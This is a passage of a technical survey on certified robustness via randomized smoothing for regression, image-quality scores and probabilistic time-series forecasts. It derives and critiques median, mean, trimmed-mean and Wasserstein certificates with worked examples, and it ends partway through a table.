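The median certificate of Chiang and colleagues applies the same bound to the share of noisy outputs at or below a chosen threshold T. This share is the mean of a function that returns 1 when f's output is at most T and 0 otherwise. The function stays between 0 and 1 even if f is unbounded, so the mean bound applies to it. If the share is p at the original input, it is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) at any input within distance R of it.

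Now let T be the output that a share Φ(R/σ) of the outputs at x do not exceed. At the changed input, the share at or below T is at least Φ(R/σ − R/σ) = ½, so the median there is at most T. The same argument works from below. Writing h_p(x) for the value below which a share p of the noisy outputs at x fall,

h_Φ(−R/σ)(x) ≤ median at x + δ ≤ h_Φ(R/σ)(x).

The certificate holds for any f. Its two ends are the 31st and 69th percentiles of the outputs at the original input for R = 0.5σ, the 16th and 84th for R = σ, and the 2nd and 98th for R = 2σ.

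Suppose the noisy outputs in the earlier example follow a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 4. Their 31st and 69th percentiles are 48 and 52. The mean bound for the same predictor, input and noise was wider, from 31 to 69, because it allows for a step from 0 to 100 even when there is no sign of one in the outputs.

The mean bound can also be the tighter of the two. If half the outputs are 0 and half are 100, the 31st percentile is 0 and the 69th is 100, so the median certificate allows the prediction to move across the whole range. The mean bound is still 31 to 69. Median smoothing is therefore a poor choice for a forecaster that jumps between two plausible outcomes under noise, like the predictor of the car at the junction.

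The percentile argument limits every percentile at once, and a mean is an average of percentiles. For the normal outputs, averaging those limits gives a range of 48 to 52 for the mean as well, so the wide range in the first case does not come from using a mean. However, the average includes the most extreme percentiles, and no finite number of queries can limit those if the outputs are unbounded.

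For a linear predictor with weights w, the noisy outputs are normal with standard deviation σ‖w‖, so the median certificate gives f(x) ± R‖w‖. The unsmoothed predictor's output can change by exactly this much, so the certificate is as tight as possible.

### Valid bounds from a finite number of queries

The true percentiles are unknown, but sorted outputs can bound them with any chosen confidence. Let p = Φ(R/σ) and sort the n outputs as K₁ ≤ K₂ ≤ … ≤ K_n. Each query has a chance of at most p of landing below the true p-th percentile, independently of the others. The q-th smallest output can fall short of the true percentile only if at least q outputs land below it. So K_q is a valid upper bound with a probability of at least

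Σ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to q − 1,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of n items. The operator picks the smallest q for which the sum reaches the desired confidence, and finds the lower bound in the same way. Chiang and colleagues print the sum with limits of 1 and q, which selects an output one place too low, so anyone coding the method should use the limits given here.

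With R = 0.5σ, 100 queries and 99.9% confidence, the upper bound is the 84th smallest output instead of the 69th. For the normal outputs above, this typically widens the range from 48–52 to about 46–54. With 1,000 queries, the bound is the 737th smallest output and the range is about 47.5–52.5. These ranks hold for any distribution of outputs because the calculation uses only their order.

The number of queries also limits the radius R. As R/σ grows, the required percentile moves towards the most extreme output, until the sample has too few outputs to estimate it. *Stochastic BIQA* (Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) requires the percentile to stay below the largest output, which caps R at about 3.3σ for 2,000 queries. If the bound must also hold with the 99.999% confidence that Chiang and colleagues use, the cap falls to about 2.5σ. Bounds close to the cap depend on a few extreme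 outputs and tend to be very wide.

A forecast of six hourly values needs twelve bounds, each with its own chance of error. A simple way to account for this is to divide the permitted overall chance of error by twelve. This requires only a slightly larger q, because the binomial sum approaches 1 quickly as q increases.

### Radii for staying within a tolerance

An operator may prefer to start from a harmless forecast error, say 50 kW, and ask how much the input can change before the forecast moves by more than that. To answer this, *RS-Reg* (Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2024) uses an accepted region, usually an interval around the base prediction f(x), and a probability P with which the output must stay inside it.

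Their basic result concerns a single query of the base predictor on a single noisy copy of the input. Suppose that at x the noisy output falls in the accepted region with a probability of at least p_A. Then it still does so with a probability of at least P after any input change with a norm up to

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(P)).

This follows from the same bound on shares as the median certificate. With p_A = 0.99 and P = 0.9, the radius is about 1.04σ. If p_A is below P, the radius is negative, so the noise alone breaks the requirement.

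The guarantee does not cover f(x + δ), the output of the predictor without added noise, or an average of several outputs. Its P also has a different meaning from the confidence in the median certificate. With P = 0.8, one prediction in five may fall outside the accepted region even when the certificate is correct. A confidence of 99.999% means that the calculation produces a false bound at most once in 100,000 times.

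For P = ½ the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is Cohen and colleagues' formula for a vote between two labels, "accepted" and "not accepted". Within this radius the median also stays in the accepted region, since an interval that holds more than half the outputs must contain their median. The percentile certificate is a little stronger because it treats the two ends of the interval separately. For normal outputs with a standard deviation of 4 and a tolerance of 8 on either side, the formula gives a radius of 1.69σ and the percentile certificate gives 2σ.

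To estimate p_A, the operator counts accepted outputs and applies the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives an exact lower limit for a probability from a count. With few queries, the radius depends heavily on the chosen confidence level. If all 100 of 100 outputs are accepted and P = 0.8, the radius for one noisy query is 1.36σ at 75% confidence and 0.66σ at 99.9%.

#### Averages and trimmed means

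Extending the guarantee to an average is harder. *RS-Reg* (Rekavandi and colleagues) shows that the average of many noisy outputs is approximately normal, but its mean and spread depend on the unknown δ, so the result gives no radius. The paper then assumes the outputs are bounded and offers two ways to get a radius. One holds only for a very large number of queries and also assumes something about where the accepted outputs lie on average. In a test on a steep two-variable function, its radius was only slightly larger than the radius for a single noisy query.

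The other works with any number of queries but allows the average a wider range than a single output. For example, if outputs lie between 0 and 100, the base prediction is 50 and the accepted region is 45 to 55, a "discount" of 200% widens the region for the average to 35–65. In the worst case, every accepted output is 55 and every rejected one is 100. The average then stays at or below 65 if at most 10/45, or 22%, of the outputs are rejected. The chance of that is a binomial probability. Without the discount, one rejected output could push the average outside the accepted region.

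The α-smoothing of Rekavandi and colleagues, which averages the outputs after trimming a share α from each end, needs neither the discount nor the output limits. Suppose each noisy output falls in the accepted interval with probability q. If the number of rejected outputs is at most the number trimmed from one end, trimming removes every rejected output that lies beyond the accepted ones, and the average of the rest must lie in the interval. The trimmed mean is therefore accepted with a probability of at least

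Pr(B ≤ αn), where B has a binomial distribution with n trials and probability 1 − q,

with αn rounded to a whole number. Take q = 0.9 and n = 50. Without trimming, all 50 outputs must be accepted, which has a probability of 0.5%. Trimming 10% from each end raises the guaranteed probability to 62%, still below the 90% for a single noisy query. Trimming 15% gives 94% and trimming 20% gives 99%. The share trimmed must exceed the expected share of bad outputs by some margin, here about 3.6 percentage points, before averaging helps at all.

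To get a radius, the operator finds the q at which the trimmed mean just reaches the required P and substitutes it for P in the formula above. With n = 50, α = 0.2 and P = 0.9, this q is about 0.855. For p_A = 0.99, the radius rises from 1.04σ for a single noisy query to 1.27σ for the trimmed mean. This guarantee does cover a smoothed prediction computed from a finite number of queries, but it holds only with probability P.

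Rekavandi and colleagues tested α-smoothing on a model that estimates a camera's position from a photograph. They used 1,633 photographs from three outdoor scenes in Cambridge and accepted errors of 1 or 5 metres, depending on the scene. They added 1.5 metres to the position error of any photograph whose certified radius was too small. The median of this penalized error was lower with the trimmed mean than with the base predictor at every radius in all three scenes. For the scene also used in *RS-Reg*, the results without a discount nearly matched those of plain averaging with a 200% discount. However, the researchers estimated p_A from 100 queries at 75% confidence, so up to a quarter of the estimates could be too high.

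#### What the accepted region is centred on

Both methods place the accepted region around the base prediction f(x), but the operator deploys the smoothed predictor. Zhang and Frank criticize this mismatch and say that centring the region on the smoothed prediction invalidates the guarantee. The proofs assume the region is fixed in advance, whereas a smoothed prediction comes from random queries.

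An operator can still bound how far the smoothed forecast moves. If the clean and corrupted forecasts both lie within 50 kW of f(x), they lie within 100 kW of each other. But this doubles the tolerance, and each forecast has its own chance of leaving the region, so with P = 0.9 the combined guarantee has a probability of only 0.8. During a fault, the operator can compute the base prediction only from the corrupted input. If that prediction is erratic, few noisy outputs will fall near it and the method will return no radius, even if the smoothed forecast is stable.

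### Variance and slope

Zhang and Frank start from the smoothed prediction and limit its movement. Their certificates concern the mean, and the basic version needs no output limits. Let C be the variance of the noisy outputs at x. Moving the input by δ changes the mean only by giving more weight to some noisy copies and less to others. The new weights have a variance of e^(R²/σ²) − 1 relative to the old ones. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean can move by at most the product of the two standard deviations:

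|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ √C · √(e^(R²/σ²) − 1).

For outputs with a standard deviation of 4 and R = 0.5σ, the limit is 2.13, slightly above the median's limit of 2. The 2.13 limit holds even if the outputs are not normally distributed.

The slope of the smoothed predictor makes the bound sharper. If its gradient has length G, the straight-line trend accounts for σ²G² of the variance, the minimum given earlier, and can move the prediction by at most RG. Only the remaining variance can come from bends, so

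|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ RG + √(C − σ²G²) · √(e^(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²).

The table applies these bounds to a prediction of 50 whose noisy outputs have a standard deviation of 4.

| Certificate | Range for R = 0.5σ | Range for R = 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, output limits 0 and 100 | 31 to 69 | 2 to 98 |
| Median, normal outputs | 48 to 52 | 42 to 58 |
| Mean, variance only | 47.9 to 52.1 | 21 to 79 |
| Mean, variance and slope, all variance from the slope | 48 to 52 | 42 to 58 |
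| Mean, variance and slope, slope of zero | 49.3 to 50.7 | 22 to 78 |

At the smaller radius, knowing that the slope is zero reduces the permitted movement to about a third of the median's. At the larger radius, the exponential term dominates, and the median gives a much tighter bound unless the slope explains most of the variance. Output limits, where they exist, restrain this growth. Zhang and Frank also derive a version that combines the limits with the mean, variance and slope, but it has no closed formula and needs a numerical solver.

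The wrapper can estimate the slope with only black-box access, because the gradient of a smoothed function is the average of each noise vector times its output, divided by σ². The wrapper must therefore keep each noise vector with its output. It needs only the gradient's length, since estimating the full gradient would take too many queries for a long input.

Zhang and Frank's method gives a weaker confidence guarantee than the median certificate, whose binomial sums are exact for any number of queries. Their method relies on estimates of variance and slope being approximately normal when there are many queries, and they acknowledge that this gives no strict guarantee for a finite number. On one test image, their estimated radius was within 10% of its long-run value after 5,000 queries and within 5% after 10,000. Rare extreme outputs can make the estimated variance far too low, as with the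 random error of a mean.

#### How much the extra information gains

The main test used a network that estimates how far a handwritten digit has been rotated, with an average error of 4.5 degrees. Zhang and Frank certified 100 images for a movement of at most 10 degrees, using the best noise level for each method. All the methods they compared use limits on the output except α-smoothing, which does not need them.

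| Method | Best σ | Mean certified radius | Correct within 10° and certified at R = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits, mean and variance | 0.06 | 0.090 | 2% |
| Limits, mean, variance and slope | 0.75 | 0.210 | 95% |
| α-smoothing | 0.06 | 0.120 | 39% |

Most of the gain comes from the slope, since without it the new certificate did worse than α-smoothing. The new certificate also allowed much more noise than α-smoothing, which certified none of the images at σ = 0.5 and above because too few noisy outputs fell near the base prediction.

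A second test was closer to the operator's situation because it used a ready-made model that estimates age from a photograph of a face. With no retraining and a tolerance of 6 years, the full certificate gave a mean radius of 2.15 and α-smoothing gave 0.82. α-smoothing gave no radius for 59 of the 100 faces.

These large radii call for caution because Zhang and Frank chose the noise level that gave the largest radius, which was σ = 0.75 on pixels that range from 0 to 1. They report that the age estimates grow less accurate as the noise increases. Heavy noise can push a model towards giving everyone a similar age, which is stable but of little use. At σ = 0.06, the lightest noise in the test, the radii were 0.126 and 0.097, an advantage of 30%. The digit test is better evidence for the method, since 95% of the predictions were still accurate at the heaviest noise level. The comparison was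 not exactly like for like in either test, because the 90% figure used throughout was the confidence of the new certificate but the required probability P for α-smoothing.

Zhang and Frank also attacked the smoothed digit model to test how tight its certificates were. On 82 of 100 images, the attack moved the prediction by 10 degrees, using a change that averaged 3.4 times the certified radius. On the other 18, it found no such change within the search limit. The attack may have missed smaller changes that would have worked, so the certificates could be tighter than this ratio suggests.

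In two of the 100 cases the certificate was false, because the attack succeeded inside the certified radius, once at only 39% of it. Zhang and Frank set the confidence at 95%, which permits about five such errors in 100, so the result agrees with their theory. But an operator who issues a forecast every hour at that confidence should expect about one false certificate a day, and would do better to use a stricter level, which requires more queries.

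### Certified boxes and image scores

The median certificate has the longest record of use on real models. Chiang and colleagues applied it to object detectors, treating each of a box's four coordinates and its label as a separate number. They counted a box as certifiably correct if its label could not change and every box within the certified coordinate ranges had an overlap above 0.5 with the true box. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. To verify the overlap condition, it is enough to check the 16 boxes formed from the extreme values of the coordinates.

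Chiang and colleagues tested a smoothed YOLOv3 detector on the 5,000 test images of COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, using σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.36. With a denoiser, the detector had an average precision of 32.0% but a certified average precision of only 4.2%. Without one, the figures were 9.5% and 0.4%. They say these results are far below what real applications require.

Results on 500 images show how quickly the guarantee weakens as the radius grows. They include only boxes with a detector confidence score of at least 0.8. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds.

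| Radius | Certified precision | Certified recall |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the input | 89.3% | 16.1% |
| 0.10 | 63.1% | 13.5% |
| 0.25 | 41.4% | 10.8% |
| 0.36 | 28.9% | 9.1% |
| 0.50 | 15.8% | 6.8% |

The figures for an unchanged input are ordinary precision and recall. Certified precision falls faster because it counts every false box that some change within the radius might produce. When Chiang and colleagues attacked the smoothed detector, recall fell by only 1.1%, which they take as a sign that the certificate is loose. The small drop could also mean that the attack was weak, since it used only 20 steps and estimated each gradient from five noisy copies.

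Image-quality models are closer to ordinary regression, since they give a photograph a single score that should match human judgements. Someone trying to win a benchmark has a reason to raise the score without improving the picture. In *Stochastic BIQA*, Shumitskaya and colleagues applied median smoothing to five such models, with 2,000 queries per image. They compared smoothing without a denoiser, with a denoiser trained only to restore the clean image, and with one also trained to preserve the scores. The table gives averages over the five models on KonIQ, a collection of about 10,000 photographs. Width is the certified range as a share of the model's full scale. Correlation lost is the fall in rank correlation with human scores, where a correlation of 1 means that the model and people rank the images in the same order.

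| Wrapper | Width, R = 0.06, σ = 0.12 | Correlation lost | Width, R = 0.36, σ = 0.18 | Correlation lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median only | 1.3% | 0.25 | 5.3% | 0.38 |
| With ordinary denoiser | 1.5% | 0.10 | 6.8% | 0.14 |
| With score-preserving denoiser | 1.0% | 0.06 | 4.3% | 0.09 |

A range of about 5 points on a 100-point scale is a usable guarantee, much better than anything achieved for detectors. Adversarial changes with a norm of 0.36 raised the unprotected models' scores by an average of 5.0% of the scale, while the certificates for the smoothed models allowed a rise of only between 2.1% and 3.4%. The observed rise after smoothing was below 0.3%, but Shumitskaya and colleagues had designed the changes to fool the unprotected models, so this is weak evidence of how the smoothed models would withstand an attacker who knows about the smoothing.

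The median without a denoiser has a narrower certified range than the median with an ordinary one, even though its predictions are much worse. Noise causes the model to give all the photographs low scores, so the scores cluster together and the median cannot move far. Choosing between the two by certified width alone would therefore favor the less useful predictor.

The score-preserving denoiser performs best, but training it requires human scores and gradients through the model. The stability goal for classifiers also required such gradients. The denoisers transferred poorly to new kinds of photograph. On an unseen dataset, a denoiser trained on one collection lost 0.07 to 0.13 in rank correlation, while one trained on three lost 0.04.

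In a later comparison, *FS-IQA* (Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2025) found no difference in accuracy between the mean, the trimmed mean and the median. With each rule, the rank correlation with human scores, averaged over three image-quality models on KonIQ photographs, was 0.66 at σ = 0.1, 0.38 at σ = 0.25 and −0.04 at σ = 0.5. An ordinary denoiser raised these to 0.84, 0.74 and 0.63. The rule for combining outputs determines which certificate is available, but the wrapped model's accuracy in this comparison depended on the noise level and the denoiser.

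*FS-IQA* adds noise to the model's internal features and keeps a correlation of 0.91 at all three levels. But it retrains the part of the model that produces the score, so it is not a wrapper. It also converts feature noise into an input radius by treating the network as linear near the image, so the radius is approximate.

### Errors and changes outside the guarantee

None of these bounds includes the true target. For the 100 faces, the unmodified age model was wrong by 6.7 years on average, more than the 6 years of movement that the certificates allowed.

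Unstable predictions are sometimes also inaccurate. In the Cambridge scenes, every photograph where the model placed the camera off its actual path had a negative radius, often because of poor light or an obstructed view. On the rotated digits, nearly all the certified predictions were within 10 degrees of the truth. The proofs do not guarantee a link between instability and error, but an operator could use a missing certificate as a warning on such data after checking past forecasts for that link.

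*Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet imply model security, describes the guarantees of randomized smoothing as covering additive perturbations. Any corruption of a reading, including a frozen sensor or a delayed signal, can be written as an addition to it, but the certificate applies only if the whole addition has a norm of at most R. For larger additions, the operator can recompute the range with a larger R, until the range is too wide to use or there are too few queries to support it. Beyond that, the smoothed forecast may still be stable, but only tests can establish whether it is.

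## Guarantees for forecasts over time

A probabilistic forecast for the next six hours consists of six distributions, and the turbine operator needs a limit on how far each can move. Yoon and colleagues proved such a limit for small input changes. Their proof, like the median certificate, relies on the fact that a small change in the input can alter the share of noisy outputs below any threshold by only a limited amount.

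### Smoothing a distribution

Many probabilistic forecasters work by sampling. DeepAR, the recurrent network that Yoon and colleagues use, generates possible futures one step at a time, and the spread of about a hundred of these paths gives the forecast distribution. To smooth the forecaster, the wrapper adds new noise to the recorded history for each path and samples one path from that noisy history. It keeps all the paths without averaging them.

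The result is a mixture of the forecasts that the base predictor makes for different noisy histories. If F_{x+z}(r) is the probability that the base predictor gives to an outcome of at most r when noise z is added to the history x, the smoothed forecast has the cumulative distribution

G(r) = E[F_{x+z}(r)].

Smoothing needs no more paths than ordinary sampling, but the model has to process the history again for each path. The smoothed forecast is also wider than the forecasts it combines. If each of those has a standard deviation of 30 kW and the noise gives their means a standard deviation of 40 kW, the smoothed forecast has a standard deviation of √(30² + 40²) = 50 kW. So if a model's uncertainty was about right on clean data, smoothing will make it too large.

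### Measuring how far a forecast moves

Yoon and colleagues measure movement by the 1-Wasserstein distance, the average gap between the quantiles of two distributions:

W₁ = ∫₀¹ |q(u) − q′(u)| du.

q(u) and q′(u) are the values below which a share u of each distribution falls. The distance has the same units as the forecast, so moving a whole distribution up by 50 kW gives a distance of 50 kW. Doubling the standard deviation of a normal forecast from 100 to 200 kW without changing its mean gives a distance of about 80 kW.

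The Wasserstein distance also limits errors in decisions based on the forecast. If a retailer's cost changes by at most $3 for each unit of demand, its expected cost changes by at most $3 times the distance. The limit is weaker for decisions that depend on a rare outcome, because a distance of 10 kW could mean that every quantile moved by 10 kW, or that only the top 1% moved, by an average of 1,000 kW.

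Yoon and colleagues call a forecaster ε–η robust to added errors at an input if every error with a norm below η moves the forecast distribution at each future step by less than ε. Their full definition also covers input changes that should change the forecast. It applies the matching change to the original forecast and compares the result with the forecast from the altered input. For example, if the forecast starts an hour later, the comparison drops the first hour of the original forecast.

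### The rate at which the forecast can move

Theorem 1 of Yoon and colleagues limits the movement of the smoothed forecast per unit of input change, as the change δ shrinks to zero:

lim sup W₁(G_x, G_{x+δ}) / ‖δ‖ ≤ (1/σ) ∫ φ(Φ⁻¹(G(r))) dr.

G_x and G_{x+δ} are the smoothed distributions at the two inputs, G is short for G_x, and φ is the standard normal density. The proof has three steps.

1. Fix a threshold r. G(r) is the average over the noise of a quantity between 0 and 1.
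2. A small movement of the input changes such an average at a rate of at most φ(Φ⁻¹(G(r)))/σ. The rate is 0.40/σ where G(r) is one half, 0.18/σ where it is 0.9 and 0.03/σ where it is 0.99.
3. The Wasserstein distance equals the area between the two cumulative curves, so adding up the rates over all thresholds limits the distance.

For a normal smoothed forecast with standard deviation s, the integral equals s and the limit is s/σ. With s = 4 and σ = 2, the limit is 2 output units per unit of input change, so an input change of norm 0.1 can move the forecast by about 0.2 output units.

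Among forecasts with the same standard deviation s, a normal forecast gives the largest integral. Integration by parts turns the integral into the covariance between the forecast's quantiles and those of a standard normal distribution, which cannot exceed s. The operator can therefore use s/σ for any smoothed forecast with a finite standard deviation. For a forecast split equally between 0 and 100, s is 50 and the integral is about 40.

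The weakness of this limit is that it grows with the forecast's spread, whatever the cause. For example, again with σ = 2, one base predictor might ignore its input and always return a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 4. Another might return a single number, w·x, with ‖w‖ = 2, so that the noise spreads its outputs with a standard deviation of 4. Both have a limit of 2 units per unit of input change, although the first forecast never changes and the second can change at that rate. A forecaster that correctly reports high uncertainty therefore gets a worse guarantee than an overconfident one.

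If a forecaster outputs quantiles, the operator can avoid this by treating each quantile as an ordinary predicted number. The median certificate then limits how far the predicted 90th percentile, for example, can move. The width of the certificate's range depends only on how that number changes under noise, so it is zero for the predictor that ignores its input.

### Heavy tails and larger changes

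The integral is infinite if extreme outcomes are too likely, as they are for a Cauchy distribution. Yoon and colleagues give a condition that keeps it below a fixed constant at every input. The condition requires a function ψ(r), with a finite integral from 0 to infinity, such that the base forecast gives outcomes of size r or more a probability of at most ψ(r), whatever the input. The condition holds if the forecast's mean and variance stay within fixed limits. Normal, negative binomial and Student's t forecasts (with more than two degrees of freedom) meet it if their means and scales are bounded.

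A linear forecaster does not meet this condition, because its mean grows without bound as the readings grow. The limit at any one input can still be finite, as in the w·x example.

The theorem is local, which matters most when the smoothed forecast includes a rare extreme value. For example, a forecast might assign 99.9% probability to 0 and 0.1% to 1,000. For this forecast, the table compares the movement estimated from the local rate with the largest possible movement.

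| Norm of the input change | Local rate times the norm | Largest possible movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| σ | 3.4 | 17 |
| 2σ | 6.7 | 137 |

Yoon and colleagues tested attacks of up to 2.8σ on three datasets and 14σ on the fourth, relative to the readings, so the local theorem provides little guarantee against attacks this large.

The tail condition does lead to a guarantee for changes of any size. The movement is at most C‖δ‖, where

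C = (1/σ) · ∫ψ(r) dr · E‖z‖

and z is standard normal noise with one value for each reading. Its average norm is about 9.8 for a history of 96 readings. For a turbine rated at 2,000 kW, ψ equals 1 up to 2,000 and 0 above, so C is about 19,500/σ. With σ = 0.5, an input change of norm 0.1 could then move the forecast by 3,900 kW, nearly twice the turbine's maximum.

Most of that excess comes from the proof. Only the noise in the direction of the input change matters, and its average size is 0.80 no matter how long the history is. The limit is even tighter for bounded power, because the rate at each threshold never exceeds 0.40/σ. Adding this up from 0 to 2,000 kW gives 800/σ, or 160 kW in the same example.

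The percentile limits behind the median certificate also apply to larger changes. Averaging them over all percentiles gives a limit on the Wasserstein distance, but when outputs are unbounded, the most extreme percentiles have no limit, as with the mean. If the smoothed forecast is normal, every percentile can move by at most sR/σ within a radius R, so the local rate holds at any distance.

### Several future steps

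Yoon and colleagues extend the theorem to several horizons by applying it to each future step separately, which leaves out how the steps relate to each other. In a two-hour forecast, for example, the power in each hour might be equally likely to be 0 or 100. The total is then 0 or 200 if the two hours always match, but always 100 if they always differ. An input change that switched the forecast from matching hours to differing hours would remove all uncertainty about the total, yet the Wasserstein distance between the old and new forecasts would be zero at each step.

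The operator can fix this for any quantity chosen in advance. The wrapper keeps whole sample paths, so the operator can add up the power along each path and apply the theorem to the distribution of totals.

The earlier bound on shares of noisy outputs also applies to the probability of an event over the whole period. If the smoothed forecast gives an event probability p, an input change of norm R can raise that probability to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ). For R = σ/2, a 1% chance of producing less than the contracted energy could rise to at most 3.4%.

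*TrajRS* (2026) certifies predictions of where pedestrians will walk, using events defined over whole paths. One event requires every predicted path to stay within a safety distance of the true path, and another requires this only of the predicted path closest to the truth. Both events depend on the true path, so they are useful for evaluating a predictor on past data but cannot provide a guarantee while the car is driving. The method of Bahari and colleagues has the same limitation for models that predict several alternative paths, because it certifies the alternative closest to the truth.

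Bahari and colleagues contrast smoothing with conformal prediction, which uses past errors to build intervals that contain the true value a stated share of the time. Unlike smoothing, conformal prediction gives a guarantee about the actual outcome, but the standard guarantee requires new data to resemble past data, and a sensor fault can violate that requirement. Smoothing requires only a limit on the size of the input error.

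Forecasts made at successive times share readings. If each hourly forecast uses the last 96 hourly readings, one bad reading affects 96 forecasts. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) therefore requires an attacker to make the same change to a reading in every history that contains it. A certificate for a single forecast is still valid under this constraint, but it allows a different worst-case change every hour and does not limit how many of the 96 forecasts one error can spoil.

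### When one bad reading arrives

If the operator makes a 24-hour forecast at noon and the one o'clock reading is badly wrong, an updated forecast could differ sharply from the noon forecast for all the remaining hours. Yoon and colleagues designed a second algorithm, future smoothing, for this case. It works with autoregressive forecasters, which predict each future value from the values before it, including earlier future values.

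1. Leave the history up to noon as recorded.
2. For each later hour, use the new reading if it has arrived, and otherwise the mean forecast for that hour.
3. Add noise to these later values many times, and sample a forecast for the next hour each time.
4. Average the samples to get the mean forecast for that hour, and use it in the hours after it.

In this guarantee, the input change is the distance between the new readings and the earlier forecasts for the same hours. Under the same kind of tail condition, the remaining forecasts change by at most a constant times this distance.

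The constant can grow quickly along the horizon, because an error in one hour enters the forecasts for all later hours. If each hour's forecast can move by at most 0.5 per unit of change in the values before it, the published argument adds this new error to the old one, so the possible error grows by a factor of 1.5 with every further hour. By the 23rd hour after the bad reading, the limit is about 3,700 times the original error. In the Euclidean norm, however, the squares of the errors add, which reduces the factor to √1.25, or about 1.12, and the limit for the 23rd hour to 5.8 times the original error.

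Future smoothing does not change the mean forecasts of a forecaster that always predicts the latest value, because averaging does not change a linear predictor. If the one o'clock reading is 10 units too low, every later mean forecast is 10 units too low, with or without the noise.

In the same simple model, future smoothing also understates the uncertainty of longer forecasts. Suppose the process changes by a random step with a standard deviation of 1 each hour. Ordinary sampling accumulates this uncertainty, so the 24-hour forecast has a standard deviation of √24, or about 4.9. Future smoothing passes only the mean from one hour to the next, so with σ = 1 the standard deviation stays at about 1.4. The algorithm's tests compare point forecasts, which would not show the lost uncertainty. An operator who needs a distribution should check how often the outcome falls inside the forecast intervals.

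Like other forms of smoothing, the algorithm also dampens the response to a surprising but accurate reading, such as one that records a real drop in the wind at one o'clock.

### Many series at once

A model that predicts many series together can be attacked indirectly. An attacker who wants to change the forecast for one share price could leave its history alone and alter the histories of a few others. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* smooths such models by adding noise to every reading of every series. For d series, let G(r) be the probability that all of them are at or below their own thresholds, listed in r, and let G_δ(r) be the same probability after an input change δ. The paper proves that

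sup_r |G(r) − G_δ(r)| ≤ (√d/σ)‖δ‖,

where the norm covers all readings of all series. Unlike Theorem 1 of Yoon and colleagues, this holds for changes of any size. It also covers the relations between series, because G is a joint probability.

However, the guarantee limits a gap in probability, which can differ greatly from how far the forecast moves in its own units. If a forecast changes from exactly 1,000 kW to exactly 1,001 kW, the gap is 1, the largest possible, but the Wasserstein distance is only 1 kW. Conversely, a gap of 0.01 could mean that 1% of the distribution moved by a million kW.

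A limit of 1 or more is uninformative, since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. With ten series, the number in the paper's experiments, the limit reaches 1 when the norm of the change is only 0.32σ. The factor √d is unnecessary, because an earlier line of the proof gives a limit of 0.80‖δ‖/σ for any number of series. The best limit that holds for every forecaster is 2Φ(‖δ‖/(2σ)) − 1.

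| Norm of the input change | Published limit, ten series | 0.80‖δ‖/σ | Best general limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 0.5σ | 1.58 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| σ | 3.16 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

Pooling the sampled forecasts, as Yoon and colleagues do, is the correct way to implement the method. The paper's printed algorithm averages them, although its theorem is about the mixture that pooling produces. With 100 independent samples, the average has at most a tenth of the mixture's spread, so it badly understates the uncertainty.

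### Measuring the input change differently

All these guarantees measure the input change in the ℓ2 norm, which often fits time series poorly. For example, if a brief spike of height 10 arrives one reading late, the ℓ2 change is about 14, even though the series has the same shape.

Yoon and colleagues note that their theorem also applies after a reversible transformation of the input, such as converting it to frequencies. The wrapper then adds noise to the transformed values, and the guarantee measures changes on the transformed scale. But the standard Fourier transform, suitably scaled, preserves the ℓ2 norm and keeps equal independent noise equal and independent, so on its own it leaves the guarantee unchanged. To get a different guarantee, the operator would have to add more noise to some frequencies than to others.

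A more useful transformation replaces the readings with the first reading and the differences between successive readings. A sensor that reads 2 units too low throughout a history of 96 readings changes the original readings by a vector of norm 2√96, or about 19.6. After the transformation, only the first value changes, by 2. However, noise in the differences accumulates, reaching a standard deviation of 9.8σ by the last reading, so the base predictor must give sensible forecasts for histories that wander that much.

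Schumann and colleagues add noise to the vehicle's controls, which works in a similar way because an early change in acceleration affects all later positions. However, they add no noise to the starting position, so a certificate based on their noise would not cover a constant error in all the positions.

Yoon and colleagues use noise proportional to each reading in their experiments, and say the theorem applies if the forecaster is rescaled at each input. But input-dependent noise levels are still a problem after rescaling, because the wrapper would have to take the scale from the corrupted readings.

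### A guarantee for time warping

Dynamic time warping compares two series after stretching or compressing them in time. It pairs the readings of one series with those of the other, keeping their order, and chooses the pairing with the smallest total difference:

DTW(x, x′) = min √(Σ (x_i − x′_j)²),

where the sum runs over the paired readings. The late spike has a distance of zero from the original because the two peaks can be paired. In practice, users set a maximum number of steps, w, between paired readings.

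*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) gives the first certificate for this distance. It applies to anomaly detectors, which calculate a score from recent readings and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The method smooths the score by taking its median over noisy copies of the readings, and finds an ℓ2 radius r within which the alarm decision cannot change. It then converts r into a time-warping radius.

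The conversion first calculates the slack of each reading, the largest difference between it and any reading within w steps. Warping alone replaces each reading with a nearby one, so it can move the series by at most R, the norm of all the slacks. If r is no larger than R, the certified time-warping radius is zero. Otherwise, the paper gives the radius as

e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M,

where M is the largest slack.

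This formula appears to overstate the radius. The proof assumes that the worst-case change exceeds the slack on only one reading. Spreading the excess over all the readings, in proportion to their slacks, reaches the edge of the ℓ2 ball with a smaller excess, so the argument supports a radius of only r − R. With r = 1 and 50 readings that each have a slack of 0.1, the published formula gives 0.61 and the corrected one gives 0.29.

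With either formula, every series inside the time-warping radius also lies inside the original ℓ2 ball, so the time-warping certificate covers no inputs beyond those the ℓ2 certificate already covers. It shows how much warping the existing guarantee allows, but the noise must first be large enough to cover all warping within w steps as ordinary ℓ2 changes.

That requirement is harder to meet for long histories. The table shows the share of inputs with a radius above zero for the COUTA detector on computer server records with σ = 0.5.

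| Readings in each input | Warping of up to 2 steps | Up to 4 steps | Up to 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94.4% | 92.6% | 91.0% |
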